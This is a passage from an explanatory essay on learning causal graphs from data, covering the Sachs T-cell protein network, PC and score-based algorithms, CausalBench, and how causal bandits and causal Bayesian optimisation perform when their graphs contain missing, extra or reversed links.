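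| 2023 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 2.7% |

Neither version predicted the surge, and professional forecasters with much better models did little better. In December 2020, the median forecast of Federal Reserve officials for 2021 inflation was 1.8 percent. Actual inflation, on the measure they use, was over 5 percent.

The version with steady expectations matched the fall in inflation much better. Inflation halved in 2023 without any rise in unemployment, which is impossible in the other version. Surveys partly support the assumption of steady expectations, since people's forecasts for the next year rose sharply but their long-term forecasts rose much less. This may be partly because central banks had kept inflation low for decades. If so, the link from past inflation to expectations had weakened because policy had changed, as Lucas would have predicted.

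In 2023 the economists Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard explained the surge in inflation with a model that included energy prices, food prices, shortages and job vacancies as well as expectations. They attributed most of the initial surge to the price shocks and shortages, with the tight labour market becoming more important later. But the model takes those shocks as inputs, so it could not have predicted the surge without a forecast of the shocks.

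## Protein signalling: how links are lost and invented when a graph is learned from data

Economists drew their causal graphs of inflation by hand, but a program can also learn a graph from data. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first of three steps, followed by using the graph to estimate effects and then choosing a policy. A link lost or invented in the first step therefore affects the other two.

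The best-known test of such learning comes from cell biology. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) studied T cells, a type of immune cell. When an outside signal activates a T cell, molecules inside it switch one another on and off. They measured eleven of these molecules together in each of thousands of human cells, under nine conditions. Seven of the conditions included a chemical that activates or inhibits a specific molecule.

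Their program drew 17 links. Biologists already considered 15 of these well established, although the program drew one of them backwards (the link from PLC-γ to PIP3). The other two had some earlier support, one from rat heart cells and one from colon cancer cells. The program missed three established links. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reports this result as 17 correct links and no false ones, which is true only if a reversed link counts as correct.

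Sachs and colleagues then tested one of the two less familiar links, from Erk to Akt. None of the chemicals in their original experiments had acted directly on Erk. Erk correlated with another molecule, PKA, but the graph implied that reducing Erk would change Akt but not PKA. When they silenced the gene for one form of Erk, active Akt fell to about its level in unstimulated cells (P < 0.0001), and PKA showed no clear change (P = 0.28). Silencing a second form of Erk did not affect Akt. The graph had therefore correctly predicted the result of an intervention absent from its data.

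### How a program decides which links to keep

One standard method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It has four steps:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, first on their own, then among cases with the same value of one other variable, then of two others, and so on. Delete the link as soon as a test finds independence, and record which variables it held fixed.
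3. Look for trios X – M – Y in which X and Y have no link. If the test that separated X and Y did not hold M fixed, M must be a v-collider, so draw X → M ← Y.
4. Orient any other link for which one direction would create a loop or a new v-collider. Leave the rest without a direction.

For example, Raf activates Mek, which activates Erk. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between Raf and Mek and 0.6 between Mek and Erk. If the effects are linear, Raf and Erk have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which disappears among cells with the same level of Mek. The algorithm therefore deletes the link between Raf and Erk and keeps the other two.

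Sachs and colleagues used the other main approach, which gives each graph a score that rewards fit and penalises extra links. Eleven variables allow about 3 × 10²² graphs, too many to check, so the program started from a random graph, added, removed or reversed one link at a time, and mostly kept the changes that raised the score. It did this 500 times and kept the links found in at least 85 percent of the results, a cut-off that *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary. Both approaches drop a link if the graph seems to fit the data as well without it.

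### Weak links

The PC algorithm treats a failure to detect dependence as evidence of independence. At a significance level of 1 percent, a standard test deletes a link if the correlation in the sample is closer to zero than about 2.58 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. Many studies use only the 853 cells that received no specific chemical, which makes the cut-off about 0.09. A link with a true correlation of 0.05 then has a 13 percent chance of being kept. With the 5,400 cells used in the original analysis, the chance is 86 percent.

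The algorithm also keeps a real link only if every test it runs on that link detects it. If five independent tests each had a 90 percent chance of detecting the link, all five would do so only 59 percent of the time. A looser threshold keeps more real links but also more false ones. Eleven variables form 55 pairs, so if 17 pairs have real links, 38 do not. Testing at the 1 percent level would leave roughly 0.4 false links among those 38, and testing at the 10 percent level would leave about four.

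The three links missed in 2005 may have been too weak to detect. All three run from a group of molecules (PLC-γ, PIP2 and PIP3) to the rest of the network. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) cites an analysis by Scutari which found that such links, if they exist, are weak. Sachs and colleagues instead proposed that the missing links belong to feedback loops, which their type of graph can't contain. Sample size also affected their program's accuracy, which fell by 11 links when they cut the data to 420 cells.

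### Effects that cancel

More data do not help if two effects cancel. Suppose that X affects Y directly and also through M:

M = X + e₁

Y = M − X + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = e₁ + e₂. X has dropped out, so X and Y are uncorrelated, and the algorithm deletes the link between them. Yet with M held fixed, raising X by one unit lowers Y by one unit. (The noise in M matters, because if M always equalled X, nobody could observe X changing while M stayed the same.)

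The deletion leads to a second error. Let X have a variance of 1 and each noise term a variance of 0.25. M then has a correlation of 0.89 with X and 0.32 with Y, so the method keeps both of its links. The test that separated X and Y did not hold M fixed, so the third step draws X → M ← Y. The learned graph has lost the link from X to Y and reversed the link from M to Y. If the noise is normally distributed, this graph fits the data perfectly with two links instead of three, so a score that penalises extra links would also rank it above the true graph. An agent using the learned graph would conclude that setting M can't change Y, although raising M by one unit raises Y by one unit.

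Learning algorithms usually rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the structure of the true graph makes them so. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the links were random.

But with limited data, a test can miss a link even when the effects only nearly cancel. If the direct effect of X is −0.95 instead of −1, X and Y have a correlation of 0.07, which a test on 853 cells misses about 70 percent of the time. Some systems also cancel effects by design. Cold weather cools a house directly and warms it through the thermostat, so the indoor temperature of a well-heated house is almost unrelated to the weather. Cells regulate themselves too, so near-cancellation may be common in biology.

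The T-cell data contain a likely example. Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, found no visible dependence between Mek and Erk, which violates faithfulness if Mek activates Erk as biologists believe. They have good reason to believe it, since one of the chemicals in the original experiment is a Mek inhibitor known to prevent the activation of Erk. Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, recovered nearly all of the 2005 graph with a different program. That program missed this link despite having a rule for detecting links that ordinary correlation misses, such as a feedback loop whose two effects have opposite signs.

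### Invented links and undecided directions

A hidden common cause produces a spurious link. The molecules p38 and Jnk are correlated, but the 2005 graph has no link between them because PKA and PKC affect both, which accounts for the correlation. If nobody had measured PKA and PKC, no test could have separated p38 and Jnk, and the program would have kept a link between them.

Measuring the right variable badly can also leave a false link. Suppose half the variation in the measured level of Mek is noise. Raf and Erk then still correlate at 0.32 among cells with the same measured level of Mek, so the algorithm keeps a direct link between them that does not exist.

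In experiments, the treatment can be the hidden common cause. If a chemical raises the levels of two molecules, they will be correlated in data that combine treated and untreated cells. Ramsey and Andrews accounted for this by adding variables that recorded which chemicals each cell had received. With these variables, their program linked three pairs of molecules that the 2005 graph had left unlinked. Without them, it linked ten such pairs, and its graph contained several errors.

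Some learning algorithms allow for hidden common causes and leave a link's meaning open when the data don't settle it. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) tested several on simulated systems of four variables with hidden common causes. Algorithms given only observational data identified causal effects little better than guessing would. Those given data from several experimental conditions, with each case labelled by condition, were far more accurate. When the systems also contained feedback loops, none of the algorithms could reliably detect a hidden common cause.

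Even when a program finds the right links, observational data may not determine their directions, because Markov-equivalent graphs fit the data equally well. When Sachs and colleagues ran their program on 1,200 cells without the specific interventions, it found ten links but could not determine the direction of any of them.

Inhibiting a molecule changes the molecules it affects but not those that affect it, so interventions can help show the direction of a link. This requires knowing what the intervention does. In these data, the Mek inhibitor strongly changes Raf, so the graph without loops that Mooij and Heskes learned had Mek affecting Raf, the reverse of the accepted direction. There may be feedback from Mek to Raf, or the inhibitor may act on other molecules besides Mek. Most of the chemicals change how strongly a molecule acts on others without directly setting its level, so do(X =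 x) describes them poorly.

### Doubts about the accepted network

Researchers have used the T-cell data to test learning programs ever since, generally treating the accepted network as the right answer. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) still describes it as validated. But some versions of the network have 17 links, Mooij and Heskes count 18, and another version has 20. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) points out that the biologists' own version seems to contain a loop among PIP3, PLC-γ and PIP2, which no graph without loops can reproduce.

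The evidence for individual links is also uneven. Ramsey and Andrews note that the 2005 paper calls the link from PKA to Erk unconfirmed, although its diagram of accepted biology includes it. They add eight more possible links, without specifying directions, that the original researchers had reported with low confidence. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) concludes that the network may not be useful as a ground truth, partly because protein networks contain strong feedback loops.

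Mooij and Heskes compared how well the accepted network, the 2005 graph and their own graph fit the data under five sets of assumptions. The accepted network fitted worst every time. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the other two graphs had been chosen to fit these data. The published data also contain an error. The first 848 measurements of Raf and Mek under one chemical are identical to those under another.

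### What the learners get wrong

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) ran 12 learning methods on all 7,466 cells and compared the results with a 17-link version of the network, counting each missing, extra or reversed link as one error. The best method made 12 errors, PC made 22, and the score-based method GES made 30. *Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had pointed out that a graph with no links makes only 17 errors. Only seven of the 12 methods made fewer than that.

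Totals like these hide large differences in the kind of error. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) reports that the SCORE method found 18 percent of the true links, and that 81 percent of the links it drew were false. The paper's own technique learns small parts of the graph separately and combines them. In its most cautious result, it found 29 percent of the true links and drew no false ones. That graph also has 12 errors, all of them missing links.

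*Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) examined whether expert knowledge helps. It gave a learning program 853 cells and three facts from the biology literature, such as that PIP3 activates Akt. One version used only the fact that a causal path exists, and another also used the sign of the effect. The published error rates, measured against a 20-link version of the network, imply these counts:

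| | Missing | Reversed | Invented | Total errors | Pairs with a possible wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 47 of 110 |
| With three known paths | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 38 of 110 |
| With three known effects and signs | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 31 of 110 |

When the program used only the data, most of its errors were missing or reversed links, and it invented only one link. The version with signs made the most errors but scored best on Peters and Bühlmann's measure (last column). It missed and reversed fewer links, and its extra invented links did comparatively little harm.

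The measure covers only the structure of the graph, not the size or sign of the effects. When the researchers deliberately gave the program three facts with the wrong signs, it scored 35 pairs, still better than with the data alone, because even a fact with the wrong sign implies that a path exists. But the program then estimated that PIP3 suppresses Akt, so an agent trying to raise Akt would have changed PIP3 in the wrong direction. Even with correct facts, the program found almost no effect of Mek on Erk and estimated that PKA activates Raf, although the literature indicates that PKA inhibits it.

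### Suggestions from experts and language models

A language model can supply such facts much faster than a biologist can look them up. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024) combines language models with PC and other learning methods, and includes the T-cell data among its examples. The graph it treats as correct includes the three links that the original analysis missed, because biologists expect them to exist. This network is a poor test of a language model's causal reasoning, because the model's training data probably included papers describing these links, and it could reproduce them, along with any mistakes, without using the T-cell data.

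*From Guess2Graph* (2025) proposes a way to use guesses about which variables are linked, made by a person or language model that may be wrong. The program uses the guesses only to choose which links to test and in what order, and it deletes links based on the test results. The order matters because the PC algorithm holds fixed only variables that are still linked to the pair under test. If it deletes false links early, it runs fewer tests on the real ones and is less likely to delete them by mistake. With unlimited data, bad guesses would do no harm, whereas a program that accepted them as fact would keep their errors however much data it had.

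### Hundreds of genes

Newer experiments make it possible to judge a learned graph without an accepted network. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) describes a test built from two experiments on human cells, each with about 160,000 single-cell measurements. The experimenters used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time, targeting 622 genes in one cell type and 383 in the other. Each program tested received part of the data and returned a list of links between genes.

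The benchmark holds back a fifth of the cells to test those links. If a program draws a link from gene A to gene B, B's activity should change in cells where the experimenters suppressed A. The benchmark measures how strong these changes are and how often a program leaves out real effects. It also compares the links with databases of known biology, though a link missing from a database may still be real.

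Methods designed to find causes did no better than methods that weren't. Methods that used the interventions also did no better than methods that used only observational data. This contradicts results on simulated data, where interventions usually help, and it seems to contradict the T-cell study, where they were essential for finding the directions of links.

Chevalley and colleagues blame programs that cope badly with so many variables and make poor use of the interventions. The 622 genes form 193,131 pairs, so a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could leave nearly 2,000 invented links. Simulations are also an easier test, because researchers tend to generate data that match their method's assumptions. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes an open contest for better methods that the benchmark's creators ran in 2023.

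Testing links by experiment does not catch every spurious link. If gene A affects B, and B affects C, then suppressing A changes C. If a program draws an extra link straight from A to C, that link will pass the test, even though A has no direct effect on C. The extra link doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what suppressing A does to C, but it would mislead someone who plans to suppress A while a drug holds B steady, because C will then not respond.

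## Optimisers given a wrong graph on purpose

CausalBench judged programs by the links they drew. Other programs are given a graph and use it to decide what to try next. Researchers can add errors to that graph, leave the system the program acts on unchanged, and measure how much worse the results get, which nobody can do for the hormone or HDL episodes.

### Choosing the next trial

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and tries to lose as little as possible while it learns. In a causal bandit, each option sets some of the variables in a causal graph. The agent needs fewer trials because the graph lets it use results for one option to learn about others. Suppose X has ten settings and affects the target only through a yes-or-no variable Z. If the agent knows how X affects Z, it has to learn the average payoff for only two values of Z instead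 of ten values of X. But if X also has a direct effect that the graph omits, the agent will misjudge the settings of X, as doctors misjudged the heart-rhythm drugs.

Bayesian optimisation handles settings that vary continuously, such as doses. The program forecasts the result of every setting, with a margin of error, and tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement on the best result so far. Suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is 5. Setting A has a forecast of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and setting B has a forecast of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is 0.20 for A and 0.31 for B, so the program tries B. B has the worse forecast, but its larger standard deviation gives it a better chance of a large gain.

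Causal Bayesian optimisation adds a graph. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes using the graph to narrow the list of variable sets worth setting and to show which variables to adjust for when the program turns past records into starting forecasts. The program also divides each expected improvement by the cost of the trial. If B requires setting two variables and A only one, at the same cost per variable, A ranks higher, with 0.20 to B's 0.15.

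### Why not set everything?

An agent with ten controllable variables has 1,024 possible sets of variables to intervene on, counting the empty set. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim showed in 2018 that setting every controllable variable can be worse than leaving some alone.

A variable that the agent doesn't set can carry information that the agent lacks. Suppose a fair coin U, hidden from the agent, decides which of two treatments a patient needs. A nurse can see the coin and always gives the matching treatment, so the treatment given, X, always equals U. The reward is 1 when X equals U and 0 otherwise. Letting the nurse choose earns 1 every time. If the agent sets X itself, to either value, it matches the coin half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If the agent can also set a variable W that adds 0.3 to the reward, it does best to set W alone, which earns 1.3, while setting both earns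 0.8 on average.

A program whose graph omits U cannot predict this. In the graph X → reward, leaving X alone gives an average of the rewards from setting X to each of its values, so some fixed value must do at least as well. The records seem to support that graph, because the reward was always 1, whether X was 0 or 1. The program predicts a reward of 1 for either setting but gets 0.5.

Lee and Bareinboim's method uses the graph to discard sets of variables that can't be the best choice. Take the chain X → Z → Y, with no hidden common causes and a program that can set Z to any value it takes naturally. Setting X as well as Z adds nothing, and setting X alone can't beat the best value of Z, so the method keeps only Z. A spurious arrow from X to Y would make it keep the pair instead. With ten values for each variable, the program would have to search 100 combinations instead of 10, but they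 would still include the best value of Z. Losing the arrow from Z to Y would be much worse, because the method would then discard Z too and the program would set neither variable.

### Damaging the graph and nothing else

Huang and colleagues tested six methods that use a causal graph on eight simulated tasks. In one task, the method chooses doses of aspirin and statins to lower PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. For each test, they added, deleted or reversed one link in the method's graph, while the simulator that produced the trial results kept the true graph. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved with a bonus for reaching its best result early.

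Scores fell below those for the correct graphs in 52 percent of cases when a link was added, 53 percent when one was deleted and 54 percent when one was reversed. They rose in about a quarter of cases each time. On these figures, an extra link is about as harmful as a missing one.

But the correct-graph scores come from a separate set of runs, and the results of the two sets don't match. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses no graph, so it should have scored about the same in both. On a coral reef task, it scored 0.80 in the main runs and 0.16 in the others. Huang and colleagues call the differences slight, though they warn that the percentages are only coarse indicators.

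Comparing the three kinds of damage with one another avoids this problem, because those runs share a baseline. With 100 trials, the original causal method averages 0.41 over the eight tasks after an added link, 0.40 after a deleted one and 0.41 after a reversed one, so there is still no sign that missing links are worse.

One likely reason is that, on at least four of the eight tasks, the deleted or reversed link pointed into a variable that the program could set. In the PSA task, for example, the link ran from body mass index (BMI) to aspirin. Setting aspirin removes that link anyway. Losing it can make the starting forecasts less accurate, since the program may no longer adjust for BMI, but the graph still shows that aspirin affects PSA.

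The score may also fail to reflect some harm. With 100 trials, a run that makes 1 percent of the possible improvement on its first trial and then gets stuck scores 0.50, while a run that reaches 90 percent on its last trial scores 0.45. A wrong graph that makes a program get stuck early can therefore raise the program's score. Huang and colleagues introduced a second score that credits progress throughout the run, and it often ranks the methods differently.

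They also ran a companion test that hid a common cause from the program. For this test, a single table gives the scores with and without the variable hidden, with a shared baseline. On an artificial task with 100 trials, hiding the variable cut the original method's score from 0.81 to 0.70. Both figures have standard errors above 0.1, but the score also fell with 50 trials and with 20. On the PSA task, hiding BMI raised the score slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54.

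The equations behind the simulations help to explain why the harm was limited. In the PSA task, people with a higher BMI take more statins and have lower PSA. Leaving out BMI exaggerates the benefit of statins, but the benefit is real, so a high dose is still the right choice. (Aspirin raises PSA, and leaving out BMI understates this, but the program's own trials can correct it.)

In the artificial task, the program sets W and Z between −1 and 1 to make Y as low as possible:

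Z = −0.5X + noise (unless the program sets it)

Y = −W − 3ZX + noise

The hidden common cause, X, averages zero, so every fixed value of Z gives the same average Y. In records that omit X, however, Y appears to rise with 1.2Z², because X tends to be about −0.4Z. The program therefore favours Z = 0, which is as good as any other fixed value, so the false belief only wastes some trials. Y would average 1.5 higher if Z were left alone than if it were fixed. An agent trying to raise Y should therefore leave Z alone, for the same reason that the program should leave the nurse alone.

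Luck may explain much of the drop from 0.81 to 0.70. The benchmark measures progress towards −15.8, the best value in a stored set of results, but no setting can bring the average of Y below −1, so high scores seem to require lucky random draws.

### Deleting links that carry the effect

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCBO*, deleted links that were more likely to matter. On each of ten tasks, they removed one link on a path from a controllable variable to the target, then compared the results with full-graph runs that used the same random seeds. Results were significantly worse on five tasks. The largest loss was on a task based on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers, where the average best result went from −90.97 to −44.78 (lower is better). The lowest possible value with both controllable variables set is −91, so the deletion raised the regret from about 0.03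 to about 46.

Seven of the ten deletions changed the list of sets that the program considered, and all five significant losses came from those seven. The other three deletions barely changed the results. Wei and colleagues did not test adding or reversing single links, so their experiment shows that a missing link can cause significant losses but not that it is worse than an extra one.

A missing link can even help a program that has few trials. In the CompleteGraph task, the program can intervene on B, D and E, which gives it seven combinations of variables to explore in 50 steps. In one run, its estimated graph lost the path from E to the target, which cut the list to four combinations. That run ended at −3.51, better than the −2.07 reached with the true graph. When Wei and colleagues gave the program with the true graph the same shortened list at the same step, it reached −3.28.

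The gain depended on dropping the right variable. When Wei and colleagues limited the true-graph program to B, D and the two together, it reached −3 or lower in 14 of 20 runs. When they limited it to either of the pairs that include E, it never got that low. In the separate deletion experiment, removing one link from this task's graph worsened the average from −2.50 to −1.33.

### Why data can remove a link but not restore one

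The argument that missing links are worse depends on what a program can revise. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for the combination of changes that moves a whole system to a desired average state. It models each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus noise and any shift the program applies. The program starts with a range of plausible weights for each link and uses trials to narrow it. Where the graph has no link, the program fixes the weight at zero, and no trial can change it.

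A simplified case with one cause shows the difference. If the cause and the noise both have a variance of 1, and the starting belief about the link's strength centres on zero with variance V, the estimate after n observations is about

(nV / (1 + nV)) × strength seen in the data

When V is 1, the data get 99 percent of the weight after 99 observations. The estimated strength of a spurious link then shrinks to nearly zero, and that of a real link approaches its true value. Leaving a link out is equivalent to setting V to 0, which keeps the estimate at zero however many observations there are.

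Suppose that raising A by one unit raises B by 0.8, and the program must bring both from zero to an average of 1. It should raise A by 1 and B by 0.2. If its graph omits the link from A to B, it raises both by 1, and B averages 1.8. The next trial gives the same result, and the program treats the excess as noise. If A has no effect on B but the graph includes a link, the program soon estimates the link's strength at about zero and correctly raises both by 1.

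Zhang and colleagues used their method to search for gene knockouts that would bring melanoma cells into a chosen state. They learned the graph for 36 genes from 5,039 undisturbed cells. Any real link missed at that step would have been absent throughout the search.

Standard causal Bayesian optimisation is less sensitive to errors in the graph. It makes a forecast for each set of variables rather than each link, so trials of a set can correct a bad starting forecast. A missing link does lasting harm mainly when it removes a useful set from the list of sets to try. Wei and colleagues reduce that risk by always keeping each controllable variable on the list by itself, so deleting a link can remove only combinations.

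### What an extra link costs

A program can shrink a spurious link to zero only if its data reveal the link's strength, and a hidden common cause can prevent that. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, simulated a treatment that raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.236. A hidden common cause also affects both treatment and outcome. The true graph includes two instruments, variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment, like the inherited variants in the HDL studies. Here the instruments can't determine the effect exactly, but they limit its possible values. Rahman and colleagues calculated the range of effects compatible with the data under three graphs, allowing for sampling error:

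| Graph | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Extra link from one instrument to the outcome | −0.23 | 0.59 |
| Extra links from both instruments to the outcome | −0.35 | 0.67 |

All three ranges include the true effect, so the extra links don't lead to a false conclusion. But only an agent with the true graph can tell that treatment helps. More records of the same kind wouldn't change this, because most of the extra width comes from the hidden common cause rather than the sample size.

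With both extra links, the instruments are useless, and no number of records could show which action is better. The records show each person's outcome either with the treatment or without it, and the other outcome could be good or bad. The average effect can therefore lie anywhere in a range exactly 1 wide, even without sampling error. Zero is always inside that range, because each person's missing outcome could be the same as their recorded one.

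The spurious HDL link did more damage than this because drug makers treated its strength as known. They took it from confounded studies so large that the estimate looked precise. Huang and colleagues warn that a wrong graph can give an optimiser overconfident starting forecasts in the same way. The number of trials it takes to halve a false forecast is the variance of a single trial's result divided by the variance of the forecast. One trial is enough if both have a standard deviation of 0.3, but it takes 100 if confounded records have reduced the forecast's standard deviation to 0.03. Running 100 trials is feasible in a simulation, but most of the HDL trials took years and more than 12,000 patients each.

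### Counting wrong forecasts

An agent that compares candidate graphs before acting needs a measure that reflects these differences. One is Peters and Bühlmann's count of wrong forecasts, called the structural intervention distance, which has the agent adjust for whatever direct causes the graph shows. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks uses the chain X → Z → Y, which has six ordered pairs of variables. The three changes they made to it count equally as wrong links but not as wrong forecasts:

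| Change to the graph | Wrong links | Wrong forecasts (of 6) | Wrong forecasts about Y (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add X → Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete X → Z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse X → Z | 1 | 3 | 1 |

After the deletion, the agent no longer adjusts for X when it forecasts what setting Z does to X, so it mistakes their correlation for an effect. The reversal makes that forecast wrong too, and both forecasts about setting X. But with any of the three graphs, the agent correctly forecasts what setting Z does to Y, and setting Z is the best way to change Y. This fits the modest differences in the original method's scores on the task with 100 trials, which were 0.29, 0.39 and 0.33 in the order of the table.

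The distance can understate the errors caused by missing links, because it is calculated as if the agent estimates an effect even where the graph shows no path. An agent that took the deleted arrow as proof of no effect would also wrongly conclude that X affects neither Z nor Y. The distance also gives every pair the same weight, although an optimiser may care about only one target.

Wei and colleagues instead compare graphs by whether they change the next trial. They prove that, with everything else equal, two graphs lead to the same choice if the program gets the same list of sets and the same starting forecasts from both. A shared list alone doesn't guarantee the same choice, because the starting forecasts can still differ. They differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 0.05 in 141 of 323 pairs of graphs with the same list.

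### Acting on several graphs at once

When the data can't decide between graphs, an agent can still choose an action. In the job-training example, two graphs fit the ministry's records exactly but make different forecasts:

| | If motivation affects training | If training affects motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 40% in work | 58% in work |
| Train nobody | 50% in work | 32% in work |

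If the ministry averages over the two graphs, it should train everyone when it gives the second graph a probability above 0.10 / 0.36, or about 28 percent. It should also train everyone if it wants to minimise its largest possible regret, which is 10 percentage points for training everyone and 26 for closing the programme. If the two graphs are equally likely, training everyone puts 49 percent in work on average. Finding out first which graph is right, perhaps with a small randomised trial, would raise that average to 54 percent.

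An optimistic rule picks the action with the highest forecast under any graph that is still plausible. The ministry would train a first group and expect 58 percent of them to find work. If 58 percent do, no other available action could have done better. If only 40 percent find work, the ministry can discard the second graph and close the programme.

GACBO, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, applies optimism of this kind to a collection of plausible graphs. CEO gives each graph a probability and values trials partly for what they reveal about the graph. CBO-U considers only which variables directly affect the target. The table shows the average best results on the five tasks where deleting a link did significant harm, with lower values better:

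| Task | True graph | One link deleted | CBO-U | CEO | GACBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | −90.97 | −44.78 | −83.88 | −49.86 | 3.68 |
| Ackley | −7.50 | −6.05 | −6.74 | −6.82 | −5.84 |
| PISHCATGraph | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 65.28 | 0.90 |
| CCBOHealth | 5.11 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.36 | 5.83 |
| CompleteGraph | −2.50 | −1.33 | −0.57 | −1.43 | −1.23 |

The first two columns come from separate runs, but they can reasonably be compared because the true-graph program scored nearly the same in both sets. CBO-U and CEO each beat the damaged graph on four of the five tasks, while GACBO beat it on none. CEO's 65.28 is so far from the other results that caution alone probably doesn't explain it. With only 50 steps, considering several graphs isn't reliably safer than using one with a missing link, and it usually does worse than using the right graph.

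Wei and colleagues' own program uses one graph at a time but restricts changes to it. A language model and the PC algorithm propose updates, and a fixed rule rejects those that have low confidence or leave no path from a controllable variable to the target. The rule requires more confidence for large changes near the target. In one test, the researchers gave the program an update with two reversed links, one missing link and one extra link. The rule kept the update from affecting the results. When they bypassed the rule, the results got worse in all ten runs.

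None of these methods can choose correctly from the start if every candidate graph lacks the same variable. An optimistic program whose graphs all omit the nurse's hidden coin would forecast a reward of 1 for setting X but get 0.5, which none of its graphs could explain. It could still recover by leaving X alone, but only if it had kept that option.
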